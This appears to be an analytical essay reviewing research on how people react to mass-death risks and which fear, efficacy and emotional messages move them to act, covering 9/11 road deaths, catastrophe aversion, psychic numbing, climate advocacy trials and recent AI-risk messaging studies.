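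After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer (2006) argued in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that some people drove instead, and that many died as a result because driving is more dangerous.

Americans drove 0.9% more in the first eight months of 2001 than in the same months of 2000, and 2.8% more in the last three months. On rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, the increase rose from 1% to 5.2%. Fatal crashes rose too, and both driving and crashes returned to normal after about a year. Gigerenzer compared each month with the average for 1996–2000, allowed for a slight rise that had begun before the September 11 attacks, and found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected over twelve months. At 1.06 deaths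 per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the four planes.

Other researchers have questioned almost every step. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 reanalysis by Su and colleagues, who noted that American driving had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1970, so the growth after the attacks was not unusual. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where more drivers were also caught with alcohol or drugs in their blood. They blamed stress rather than a switch from planes to cars.

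Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person rose by an average of 27 miles in late 2001, compared with 10 miles in the same months of the previous five years. It rose most in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant. Traffic deaths increased where driving increased, whether or not the state was near New York.

Two other teams estimated even more deaths. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and estimated 327 a month, or about 980 in three months. Gigerenzer's figures imply about 336 for the same period. But Sivak and Flannagan found that most of the extra deaths were on local roads,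 and that a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists. Replacing flights with long drives would not produce that pattern.

Road deaths probably rose after the attacks, but it is much less certain how many of the victims would otherwise have flown, because national totals can't show whether the people who gave up flying were the ones who crashed. New security checks had also made flying slower, which gave people a reason to drive other than fear.

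After later attacks in Europe, people also avoided the kind of transport that had been attacked, but the effects on road casualties differed. After bombs killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that Underground journeys were 7.1% below forecast over the following nine months, while counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% above forecast. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than predicted, an increase of 15.4%. Car casualties did not increase.

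These attacks were deliberate as well as sudden, and nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. A traveller who avoided flying for a few months may have been reacting to any of these things. Gigerenzer contrasts the attacks with medical errors, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals without deterring many people from going there. But someone with appendicitis has no good alternative to a hospital, while many travellers could drive instead of flying.

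### How fear grows with the number of deaths

In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) ran experiments that varied only the number of deaths. In the first, 83 Spanish students read that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. Students who read about 100 deaths rated their fear 1.4 points higher than those who read about 10, but those who read about 1,000 were no more afraid than those who read about 100. The researchers found the same pattern with an earthquake and with poisonous fumes from a factory, and among Americans and Germans.

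One explanation is that people are especially afraid of losing roughly everyone they know. A disaster that kills 100 people could wipe out most of a typical social circle, and one that kills 1,000 can't do much more damage to it. In one experiment, 86 Americans said how many deaths would make them very afraid. The median answer was 100, and the median size of their social circles was 77. The researchers think this fear may have evolved because our ancestors lived in small bands, where losing the whole group could have been fatal.

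The theory predicts that people with larger social circles need more deaths to reach the highest level of fear, but the correlation between circle size and the number of deaths needed was only 0.11. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero reply that people may go by a general idea of how big a social circle is instead of counting their own friends. That could be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

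The levelling-off itself is better supported. Two of the experiments had only 30 participants each, divided into three groups, but larger ones gave the same result. Losing 1,000 euros also upset participants more than losing 100, so they could tell the two numbers apart when no lives were involved. The levelling-off is still a strange reaction to a danger in one's own town, because a disease that kills 1,000 residents is ten times as likely to kill any one of them as a disease that kills 100. Even someone who cared only about herself should fear it more.

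Distance mattered as well. When 90 German students read about a disease in Germany, their fear rose as the number of deaths went from 10 to 100. They were less afraid of a disease in Egypt, and the number of deaths made no significant difference to their fear. People who hear that AI could kill eight billion may therefore be no more frightened than if they heard it could wipe out their neighbourhood. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments read about more than 1,000 deaths.

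### One large accident or many small ones

Researchers have asked people to choose between safety policies to find out whether they would spend more to prevent deaths that come all at once. Economists call a person "catastrophe averse" if she would accept frequent small accidents to avoid a rare large one when the expected deaths are equal. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's review, three showed catastrophe aversion, three were mixed, and 13 showed the opposite preference.

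In a 1995 survey about the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25–30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate ones were. When they had to choose how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

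The wording of a choice can change which option most people prefer. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly leave 400 dead, while the other offered a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. The gamble is the more catastrophic option, and 78% preferred it when the outcomes were described as deaths, but 72% preferred the certain outcome when they were described as lives saved. When James Druckman described the outcomes in terms of both deaths and lives saved in 2001, 43% chose the certain outcome.

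Some of the 13 results are also less relevant than they look. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin told 53 people that a fatal disease threatened 100 islanders and that there wasn't enough serum to protect them fully. Giving everyone a small dose would leave each person with a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. All but one person chose to share the serum among everyone. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because sharing makes the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with sharing and 2.96 without it, a difference too small for any participant to have cared about. They presumably thought it was unfair to give the southerners no serum, and when asked which option was fairer, their answers almost exactly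 matched their choices.

The type of hazard seems to matter too. A Japanese team led by Kenshi Itaoka found catastrophe aversion when people chose between policies on nuclear power. Rheinberger found the reverse for road accidents. His estimate of *b* in the formula above was 0.84, so a crash that killed six people counted about as much as four and a half crashes that each killed one. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly catastrophe averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about what would happen to them after a disaster.

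Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Sunstein instead compared a one in a million chance that 200 million people would die with the certain deaths of 200. He thinks governments should give priority to the first danger, because losing most of a country does far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people, but he worries that they would do the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list his results among the 13. A person who treats a one in a million chance as zero would also put the 200 certain deaths first, whatever they thought about mass death, so choices like this can't separate an attitude to catastrophes from neglect of small probabilities. The Underground question avoids this problem because the deaths happen in both cases.

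### Why fear and policy choices differ

A person can be more frightened by a large accident and still want the government to prevent small ones first. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's participants imagined that a disaster was about to strike their town and considered only that disaster. In the choice studies, people imagined running a railway or a health service and had to say what they would give up. Someone who reads about both options side by side is likely to notice that the small accidents kill as many people as the large one.

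Rheinberger's participants told him afterwards that they had another reason. They would hold planners responsible for a series of small accidents but thought of a rare large one as bad luck. If the Underground has 25 separate accidents, it is obviously being run badly. A single accident might not reveal anything, unless it involves a technology people already distrust, such as nuclear power.

The choices also have a weakness, since participants made them hypothetically and usually didn't have to consider what a policy would cost. Americans who stayed off planes in 2001 did change their plans, but they were protecting themselves and their families rather than deciding what was best for the country. The two kinds of evidence therefore don't contradict each other, because fear may determine what people avoid while their votes on public spending depend more on what they think is fair and preventable.

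### Does each further death matter less?

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), using a crisis then in the news. They asked 162 students to consider sending a plane with water-purifying equipment to camps of Rwandan refugees in Zaire, where many people had a waterborne disease. The equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of the camps. That was 45% of those who needed clean water in a camp of 11,000, but 2% in a camp of 250,000.

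Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They thought the plane was worth sending in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. The researchers left out students who believed the plane would save more lives in the small camps. A large camp might be harder to help, for example because people could fight over the water or catch the disease again, but few students in an earlier version of the experiment mentioned this. In that version, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them knew that the number saved would be the same.

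In another experiment, 165 students imagined that they ran a medical charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% gave a higher number when the disease was more common. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

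Numbing was much weaker when the numbers were easy to compare. When the same students later ranked three treatments and could see how many lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them in order of lives saved. So people who neglect large numbers don't necessarily think those lives matter less. They may find it hard to judge what 10,000 lives are worth without a comparison.

In these experiments, people judged how much saving lives was worth. In an earlier study by Craig Summers and colleagues, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, people judged deaths instead. When people judged the death tolls of whole wars, *b* was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as bad. When people read the same losses as deaths per day, *b* rose to 0.99 and the numbing practically disappeared. Spreading deaths over time can therefore make people more sensitive to them,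 at least when someone divides the total into numbers small enough to grasp.

A British Academy article suggests that numbing comes from experience. Most fatal events kill few people, so we get much more practice at telling small death tolls apart than large ones. If so, people who live with frequent disasters should be better at telling large tolls apart. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara found some support for this in 2009, when Indians and Indonesians, who see more large disasters, were less willing than Americans and Japanese to gamble with many lives at once.

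### One victim and many

Slovic argues in *If I Look At The Mass* that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that compassion sometimes falls as the number of victims rises, instead of levelling off. If that were generally true, describing a danger as larger could make people care less about it.

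But a single victim can also differ from a crowd in the proportion of people at risk who can be saved. When a child falls down a well, rescuers can save everyone in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible reasons why people spend more to save an identified victim than a statistical one, and concluded that this high proportion was the most important. A high proportion also favoured the small refugee camps.

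The effect of identifying a victim may also be less reliable than its fame suggests. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to help one named girl than to relieve a famine described with statistics. In a 2023 paper, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with more people, using hypothetical donations, and found no such effect. The evidence that people respond to the proportion of victims they can save is stronger than the evidence that they respond to a name.

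### Telling the features apart

The deaths in the attacks of September 2001 were sudden and struck a large group, but the victims also had no choice and the method was unfamiliar. The attacks therefore don't isolate how people react to sudden mass death, though commentators often call them a test of it.

The Underground question comes closest to testing suddenness by itself. It kept the number of deaths, the railway and the passengers the same and changed only whether the deaths happened together. Most people thought separate deaths were worse. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero varied only the size of the group killed, with all the deaths within a week, and found that larger groups raised fear only up to about 100 deaths. They didn't test whether 100 deaths over ten years would have frightened people less.

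None of these experiments varied only whether the risk was voluntary. Nuclear accidents are less voluntary than road accidents, but they are also less familiar and harder to control, so any of these could explain the difference between Itaoka's results and Rheinberger's. Olivola and Sagara did isolate one kind of familiarity. They showed people different sets of death tolls from past events before asking them to choose between programmes that would save lives, and this changed the choices. However, someone who is used to large death tolls, for example from reading about earthquakes, may still find another hazard, such as AI, unfamiliar.

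People seem to worry more about some hazards that kill many people at once, such as nuclear power and terrorism, but these hazards have other features that could explain the worry. We therefore can't conclude from this evidence that people worry more about deaths simply because they happen all at once.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Extinction also differs from other disasters because nobody would be left to recover from it. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars, since only the second would prevent all future generations.

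In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked more than 2,000 people a version of this question, using catastrophes that killed 80% and 100% of humanity. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, and these participants were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The table shows the share who chose the second, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad".

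| What participants read | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

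The majority's answer in the first row is the one people should give if they count only deaths, so it isn't a failure to grasp large numbers. Today, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would kill about 6.4 billion people, four times the 1.6 billion who would die if the rest were killed too. Numbing would lead people to the same answer, so this experiment can't detect it.

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and don't consider the future unless something prompts them to. The versions about zebras and infertility were meant to make the immediate suffering less prominent. Both raised the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of infertility on Americans was not quite statistically significant. Reminding participants about long-term consequences also raised the share, though some may have taken the reminder as a hint about which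 answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

The last row is harder to interpret because promising a world without war, crime or sadness both draws attention to the future and gives humanity more to lose from extinction. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team, the average person expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Those who were more optimistic tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

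That survey also found that, on average, people considered it more important to fund work against extinction than other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. But Americans in the study by Coleman and colleagues ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues. Extinction probably seems more urgent when people are asked about it alone than when they rank it against other named issues.

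Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. They can argue that extinction would prevent trillions of possible future lives, but most of the people they hope to persuade will be thinking about those alive today.

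## Whether fear or a sense of efficacy leads people to act

Campaigners can describe a danger in more detail or explain what people could do about it. Psychologists have compared these approaches for decades, mostly with messages about health, and several teams have pooled the results of many studies in meta-analyses. More recently, researchers have tested messages about climate change, a danger that nobody can reduce much alone.

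### Four reviews of fear and efficacy

In 2000, Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers combined 65 studies of protection motivation theory, with about 30,000 participants, and Witte and Mike Allen pooled about 100 studies of fear appeals. Rogers and Witte were reviewing evidence for their own theories, so later reviews by other teams are a useful check. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) included only experiments that had made people feel more at risk, with 217 tests of intentions and 93 of behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people.

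The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.29 means that about 61% of people who saw the frightening message scored above the average of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%. Witte and Allen reported correlations, converted here to the same scale.

| Review | Effect of fear or threat | Effect of efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Floyd and colleagues | 0.39 (severity), 0.41 (vulnerability) | 0.54 (response efficacy), 0.88 (self-efficacy) |
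| Witte and Allen | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 0.31 on intentions, 0.23 on behaviour | Threat worked better when efficacy rose too |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 | Fear worked better with an efficacy statement |

None of the reviews found that frightening messages put people off on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the prediction that a fear appeal backfires if it doesn't assure people that they can act or that acting will help. The data didn't support this, although appeals without that assurance were less effective. Very frightening messages were no less effective than moderately frightening ones, but only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

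A sense of efficacy was at least as effective as fear in leading people to act, and in Floyd and colleagues' review self-efficacy was about twice as effective. Sheeran and another team found a similar difference in 2016 when they reviewed experiments that raised people's self-efficacy. Behaviour changed by an average of 0.47 standard deviations in those experiments, compared with 0.23 in experiments that raised people's sense of risk.

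It is less clear that fear itself caused the effects in the first column. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples measured how frightened people were. Where a study offered a choice of comparison groups, the team preferred one that had seen no message, so some of the difference may come from learning about the danger rather than being scared by it. The team's figure of 0.29 also averages attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it does not measure behaviour alone, though they report that separate analyses gave consistent results.

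### When threat and efficacy vary together

Peters, Ruiter and Kok argued in 2013 that most of this research can't show how threat and efficacy work together. Their paper, *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied the two independently and measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. In these, each factor changed behaviour only when the other was high, with an effect of 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy.

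That is roughly what we would expect if the effects of threat and efficacy multiply. Rogers's students had answered as if the effects add, but he measured only their intentions. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but they are the best suited to answering it.

The two reviews disagree about what fear does without efficacy, perhaps because they mean different things by "without". Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus already knows that vaccines exist and how to get one, so she may feel able to act even if the leaflet doesn't mention vaccination. She is in a very different situation from someone who is told in an experiment that a precaution is useless.

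Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of samples allows a rough check. It includes 15 experiments that tested a frightening message at different levels of efficacy or coping, and in 12 of them the message worked better when efficacy was higher. One of the larger experiments, Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of antismoking messages, had about 280 people at each level. The frightening version had almost no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81).

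Many of the other experiments were tiny. Smalec and Klingle's study of people with bulimia found effects of −0.60 and 1.40 on seeking help, with 22 people in each comparison. Wurtele and Maddux found the reverse in 1987. Their frightening message about exercise had its largest effect (1.42) on people who had received no efficacy message. The direction of the 15 results is fairly consistent, but their sizes aren't reliable.

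### Why health messages may be a poor guide

Nearly all of these messages recommended something individuals could do to protect themselves, such as using a condom, getting vaccinated or being tested for cancer. People can often do these things the same day, before the fear wears off.

A person who is frightened of extinction from AI has no such remedy, so the closest comparison may be the low-efficacy groups in the health experiments, where fear had little effect. Campaigners can raise her sense of efficacy, but this takes more than showing that a vaccine works. They have to convince her that enough other people will join in, that politicians will respond and that the resulting law will reduce the danger.

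Who is threatened may also matter. In a 1965 experiment on Tannenbaum and colleagues' list, F. A. Powell compared threats to the listeners' families with threats to the nation. Threats to family changed attitudes a good deal (0.84) and threats to the nation hardly at all (0.01), though each comparison had fewer than 30 people, all of them men. A third message, which threatened the listeners themselves, seems to have backfired (−0.52). That result is hard to explain and is a good reason not to rely on the study.

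In health research, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions than for those people must repeat. If that holds in politics, campaigners who use a frightening message should have more success getting signatures than getting people to attend monthly meetings.

### Seventeen messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because in both cases one person's efforts make almost no difference to her own safety. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents. A megastudy tests many messages at once on people from the same pool, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate experiments.

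The team invited other researchers to submit messages and received 60. A panel of experts ranked the 31 that were distinct and suitable without knowing who had written them, and the team used 16. The seventeenth was an exercise that had done well in an earlier trial. It asked people to write a letter to a child about their efforts to protect the planet. Each message took about five minutes. A control group watched a video about tying knots.

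Everyone then had the chance to take or promise several kinds of action.

- **Public:** sign up for a newsletter, share a video, promise to talk to others about the climate and promise to join demonstrations.
- **Political:** sign a petition, write to a representative and promise to support candidates who would act on climate change.
- **Financial:** give away some of a possible $10 bonus and promise to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

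The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers within each category.

The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with emotional benefits. Participants were asked whether sharing a video, donating and marching could help, and those who doubted it were told they were wrong. The message described how the Sunrise Movement, a campaign group, had helped to advance climate policies through a recent law. Participants were then asked to recall or imagine making a friend through climate action, and were told that taking part could make them happier. Compared with the control group, average scores rose by 10 percentage points for public action and by 6 for political and financial action. The public action scale combines promises with actions, so the 10-point rise doesn't mean that an extra 10% of people acted.

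A supplement with the same title, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*, gives results for every message. The table shows seven of them, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that could easily be due to chance.

| Message | Promise to join demonstrations | Political score | Financial score |
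|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| American nature is pure and sacred | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Threat and injustice, followed by efficacy | 2* | 4 | 4 |
| Stories that arouse hope and anger | 2* | 4 | 4 |
| Climate change as a threat to health | 4 | 2* | 4 |
| More and more Americans are angry | 1* | 4 | 3 |
| Americans share the guilt | 0* | 0* | 2* |

The guilt message said that Americans were historically responsible for a large share of emissions, and it had no measurable effect in any category. The anger message did better. It reported that 57% of Americans were angry about their country's inaction and asked people to describe a time when they or someone they knew had felt the same. The paper and its supplement differ on how strong the evidence is for the anger message's financial effect. Hearing that others are angry is different from being angry oneself,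 so the result doesn't contradict the finding that anger about injustice is associated with protest.

The message about threat and injustice is the closest to a fear appeal. It warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts, then assured people that together they could prevent the worst. Its effect on the political and financial scores was about two-thirds as large as the leading message's, and its effect on demonstrations was much smaller. But the study didn't test the threat alone, so it can't show whether fear helped or hindered.

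### How far to trust the winning message

The leading message had an advantage because it taught people that sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching were effective, and a few minutes later the researchers offered them the same four actions. Some people may have simply repeated what they had just been taught. The gains also shrank, to 7 points for public action and 3 for political action, when the researchers included only people who had completed the survey and adjusted for party, age and other characteristics.

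Promises were also easy to make. Goldwert and colleagues count 65% of the control group as committed to attending climate marches, but the group's average answer was only 38 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes").

Two of the outcomes were real actions, and other messages had the largest effect on both. A patriotic message about protecting the American way of life was best at getting people to write to a representative. It raised the odds by 27%, which would take the share who wrote from 41% to about 47%. The message about pure and sacred nature raised donations most, by about 70 cents out of $10. Even these actions required little of participants, since the researchers delivered the letters and carried out the donations of only 100 randomly chosen people. Each participant had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of losing any money.

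The gains may not have lasted. When the researchers invited everyone back two weeks later, about a quarter returned, and none of the messages showed a detectable effect. The researchers attribute this to the small sample. But the sample included about 450 people per message, which by a rough calculation is enough to detect the 10-point gain if it had fully lasted. Most of that gain had probably faded, though a small part could have remained undetected.

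### Separating efficacy from good feelings

The winning message had both an efficacy part and an emotional part, so its success doesn't show that efficacy was responsible. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe a further experiment in which 1,986 Americans saw the efficacy part, the emotional part, both parts or the video about knots. A fifth group saw both parts and also did the original writing task. The experiment measured only what people intended to do.

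The emotional and efficacy parts together raised people's intention to attend a march by 8.5 points out of 100. Each part alone raised it by only about 2 points, which could have been chance. Efficacy alone raised the intention to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels by 4.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the combination and about 2 for the emotional part.

Telling people that marching works was not enough to get them to march, which suggests that doubt about whether it works is not the only thing keeping them at home. A promise of friendship and happiness made the difference. Economists might see that promise as the sort of private benefit that Olson thought large groups must offer their members. Efficacy may have been enough to have some effect on moving money to another bank because a person can do that alone.

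### Other climate trials

Sinclair and colleagues (2025) also tested 17 messages, on 7,624 people, and measured what people intended to do. Messages that asked people to imagine the future motivated them most. Messages about efficacy made people believe that their actions had more impact but didn't consistently make them more willing to act, which suggests that willingness to act depends on more than efficacy beliefs.

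An earlier trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Alarming facts about climate change increased information sharing on social media the most, by about 12%. The action that took the most effort was a tedious task that participants did to have real trees planted. None of the messages increased it, and several reduced it. Fear may therefore lead people to take actions that need a few seconds but not ones that need effort, though this trial didn't offer any political action as demanding as a protest.

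The most useful evidence from a real protest comes from Hong Kong. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students how many of their fellow students they expected to go. They then told a randomly chosen group of them how many were planning to. Students who learned that the turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They had good reason to feel more confident in the group, but they seem to have concluded that it could manage without them. A message that boosts collective efficacy by advertising a large crowd could also make people less likely to attend.

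### Reminders of death

Perhaps warnings about extinction fail because people can't bear to think about death. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed this idea in the 1980s as terror management theory. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by seeing themselves as valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. When something reminds them of death, they first push the thought away and later defend their culture and self-esteem more fiercely. Extinction would be an especially painful reminder because it would destroy the culture too, so someone who accepts the theory might expect people to avoid the subject altogether.

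The theory once seemed very well supported. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and defensive reactions, which is large for social psychology. In a typical experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or something dull, such as watching television. They then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country.

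Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated one of these experiments in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped to design, while others devised their own. Neither group found the effect. Defenders of the theory complained that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required. Another team reanalysed the data under several inclusion rules and still found little sign of an effect. One failed replication doesn't refute 277 experiments, but it suggests that many other experiments failed and were never published.

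The research on fear appeals doesn't support the theory either. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, 89 of the 248 samples saw a message that used the word "death". The theory predicts that mentioning death should make a message less effective when it asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as a suntan. The review found no such pattern, and two other predictions from the theory also failed.

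Terror management theory is therefore a weak explanation for silence about extinction. It also doesn't easily explain why most Americans readily tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, or why a huge crowd marched against nuclear weapons in 1982. Some people surely do avoid the subject because it upsets them. But people may also keep quiet for reasons that don't require a theory about death, such as not having been asked or feeling silly bringing it up.

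### Whether acting creates a sense of efficacy

Activists may believe in their own influence because they have been active. John Drury and Steve Reicher interviewed people who had tried to stop a motorway link being built in London in the 1990s. Some had joined to save a local green and came away feeling that ordinary people could stand up to the authorities, even though the road went ahead. Such interviews can show that this change happens, but not how common it is, because people who came away discouraged may be harder to find.

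Following people for several years is better than surveying them once, because researchers can see whether beliefs or activism changed first. But something else, such as a new friend in the movement, could change both. To find out whether acting increases people's sense of efficacy, researchers have to get some people to act for reasons unrelated to their beliefs and compare them with people left alone.

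Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues paid randomly chosen students in Hong Kong to help estimate the size of the crowd at a 2017 march, which meant attending it. Those students were more likely to march again the next year, without further payment, if enough of their classmates had also been paid in 2017. The researchers found more evidence of new friendships than of changed political beliefs. Taking part once can therefore lead people to take part again, but social ties may explain this better than increased confidence does.

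The climate megastudy has a similar problem with cause and effect. Goldwert and colleagues concluded that their leading message worked mostly by raising people's belief that climate action helps. But participants rated that belief at the end of the survey, after they had signed, donated or refused, and someone who has just written to her representative has a good reason to say that such letters matter. The researchers could have asked a random half of the participants for their ratings before offering them anything to do. If the message had raised those early ratings just as much, acting could not have been the cause.

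## Which messages about AI move people to act

Nobody has yet tested messages about AI on the scale of the climate trials. Most of the roughly half a dozen relevant studies measured concern or willingness to act instead of action. In the two that compared extinction with other dangers from AI as a reason to act, extinction came last. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. They may be right, but the studies are better evidence of which messages people prefer than of what people do.

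### Choosing between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

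The team used a method called maximum difference scaling. A participant sees four messages, drawn at random from the 18, and picks the most and the least compelling. She does this 15 times, so each message comes up three or four times against different rivals. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message scores zero if people pick it as best as often as they pick it as worst. The method has an advantage over asking for marks out of ten, because people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them.

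Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children and then those about weapons. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Because each theme had so few messages, different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk.

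The scores compare messages with one another and don't show how many people would act on any of them. For example, 30% of people in one town might sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28% after reading about extinction, while in another town the figures might be 3% and 0%. Both towns would rank jobs above extinction, but a campaigner in the first town could use either message. And because people choose a worst message each time they choose a best one, at least one message has to score below zero, even if all 18 would move many people to act.

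The team's focus groups also gave reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People can also be wrong about what would move them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them most, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response. Clicking on an advertisement is a very small action, but it is evidence of what people do, not just what they say they would do.

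### Eleven arguments in Britain

Social Change Lab's trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, the Lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. It summarised the results in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which ZNetwork republished. Of the 11 arguments, the one about AI's effects on the environment left people most willing to act, and the one about extinction left them least willing. Job losses ranked well below the environment, although people mention them most often without prompting.

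Some of the scores appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk. The table shows them beside the American ranking.

| Theme | American ranking, October 2025 | British score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st of 6 | 58 |
| Children | 2nd of 6 | not tested |
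| Harm to relationships | not tested separately | 38 |
| Extinction | 6th of 6 | 14 |

Neither summary of the British trial explains how the Lab calculated its scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set the best argument to 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

Extinction's score of 14 needn't mean that it was a seventh as effective as the environment either, because that depends on what zero stands for. Suppose people who read no argument had an average willingness of 40 out of 100, and those who read about the environment had 50. If the Lab set zero at 40 and 100 at 50, extinction's score of 14 would mean a willingness of 41.4. The two groups of readers would then differ much less in willingness than in their scores of 14 and 100.

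In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, the Lab planned to split the sample so that different people read about different harms. If it did so at random, differences in how the groups responded are evidence that the arguments caused them. But only about 315 people would have read each argument. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to sign a petition, two groups of that size could easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance.

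Over a quarter of participants signed the petition, but the summaries don't give the number who signed after reading each argument. The total therefore doesn't show whether reading about the environment produced more signatures than reading about extinction.

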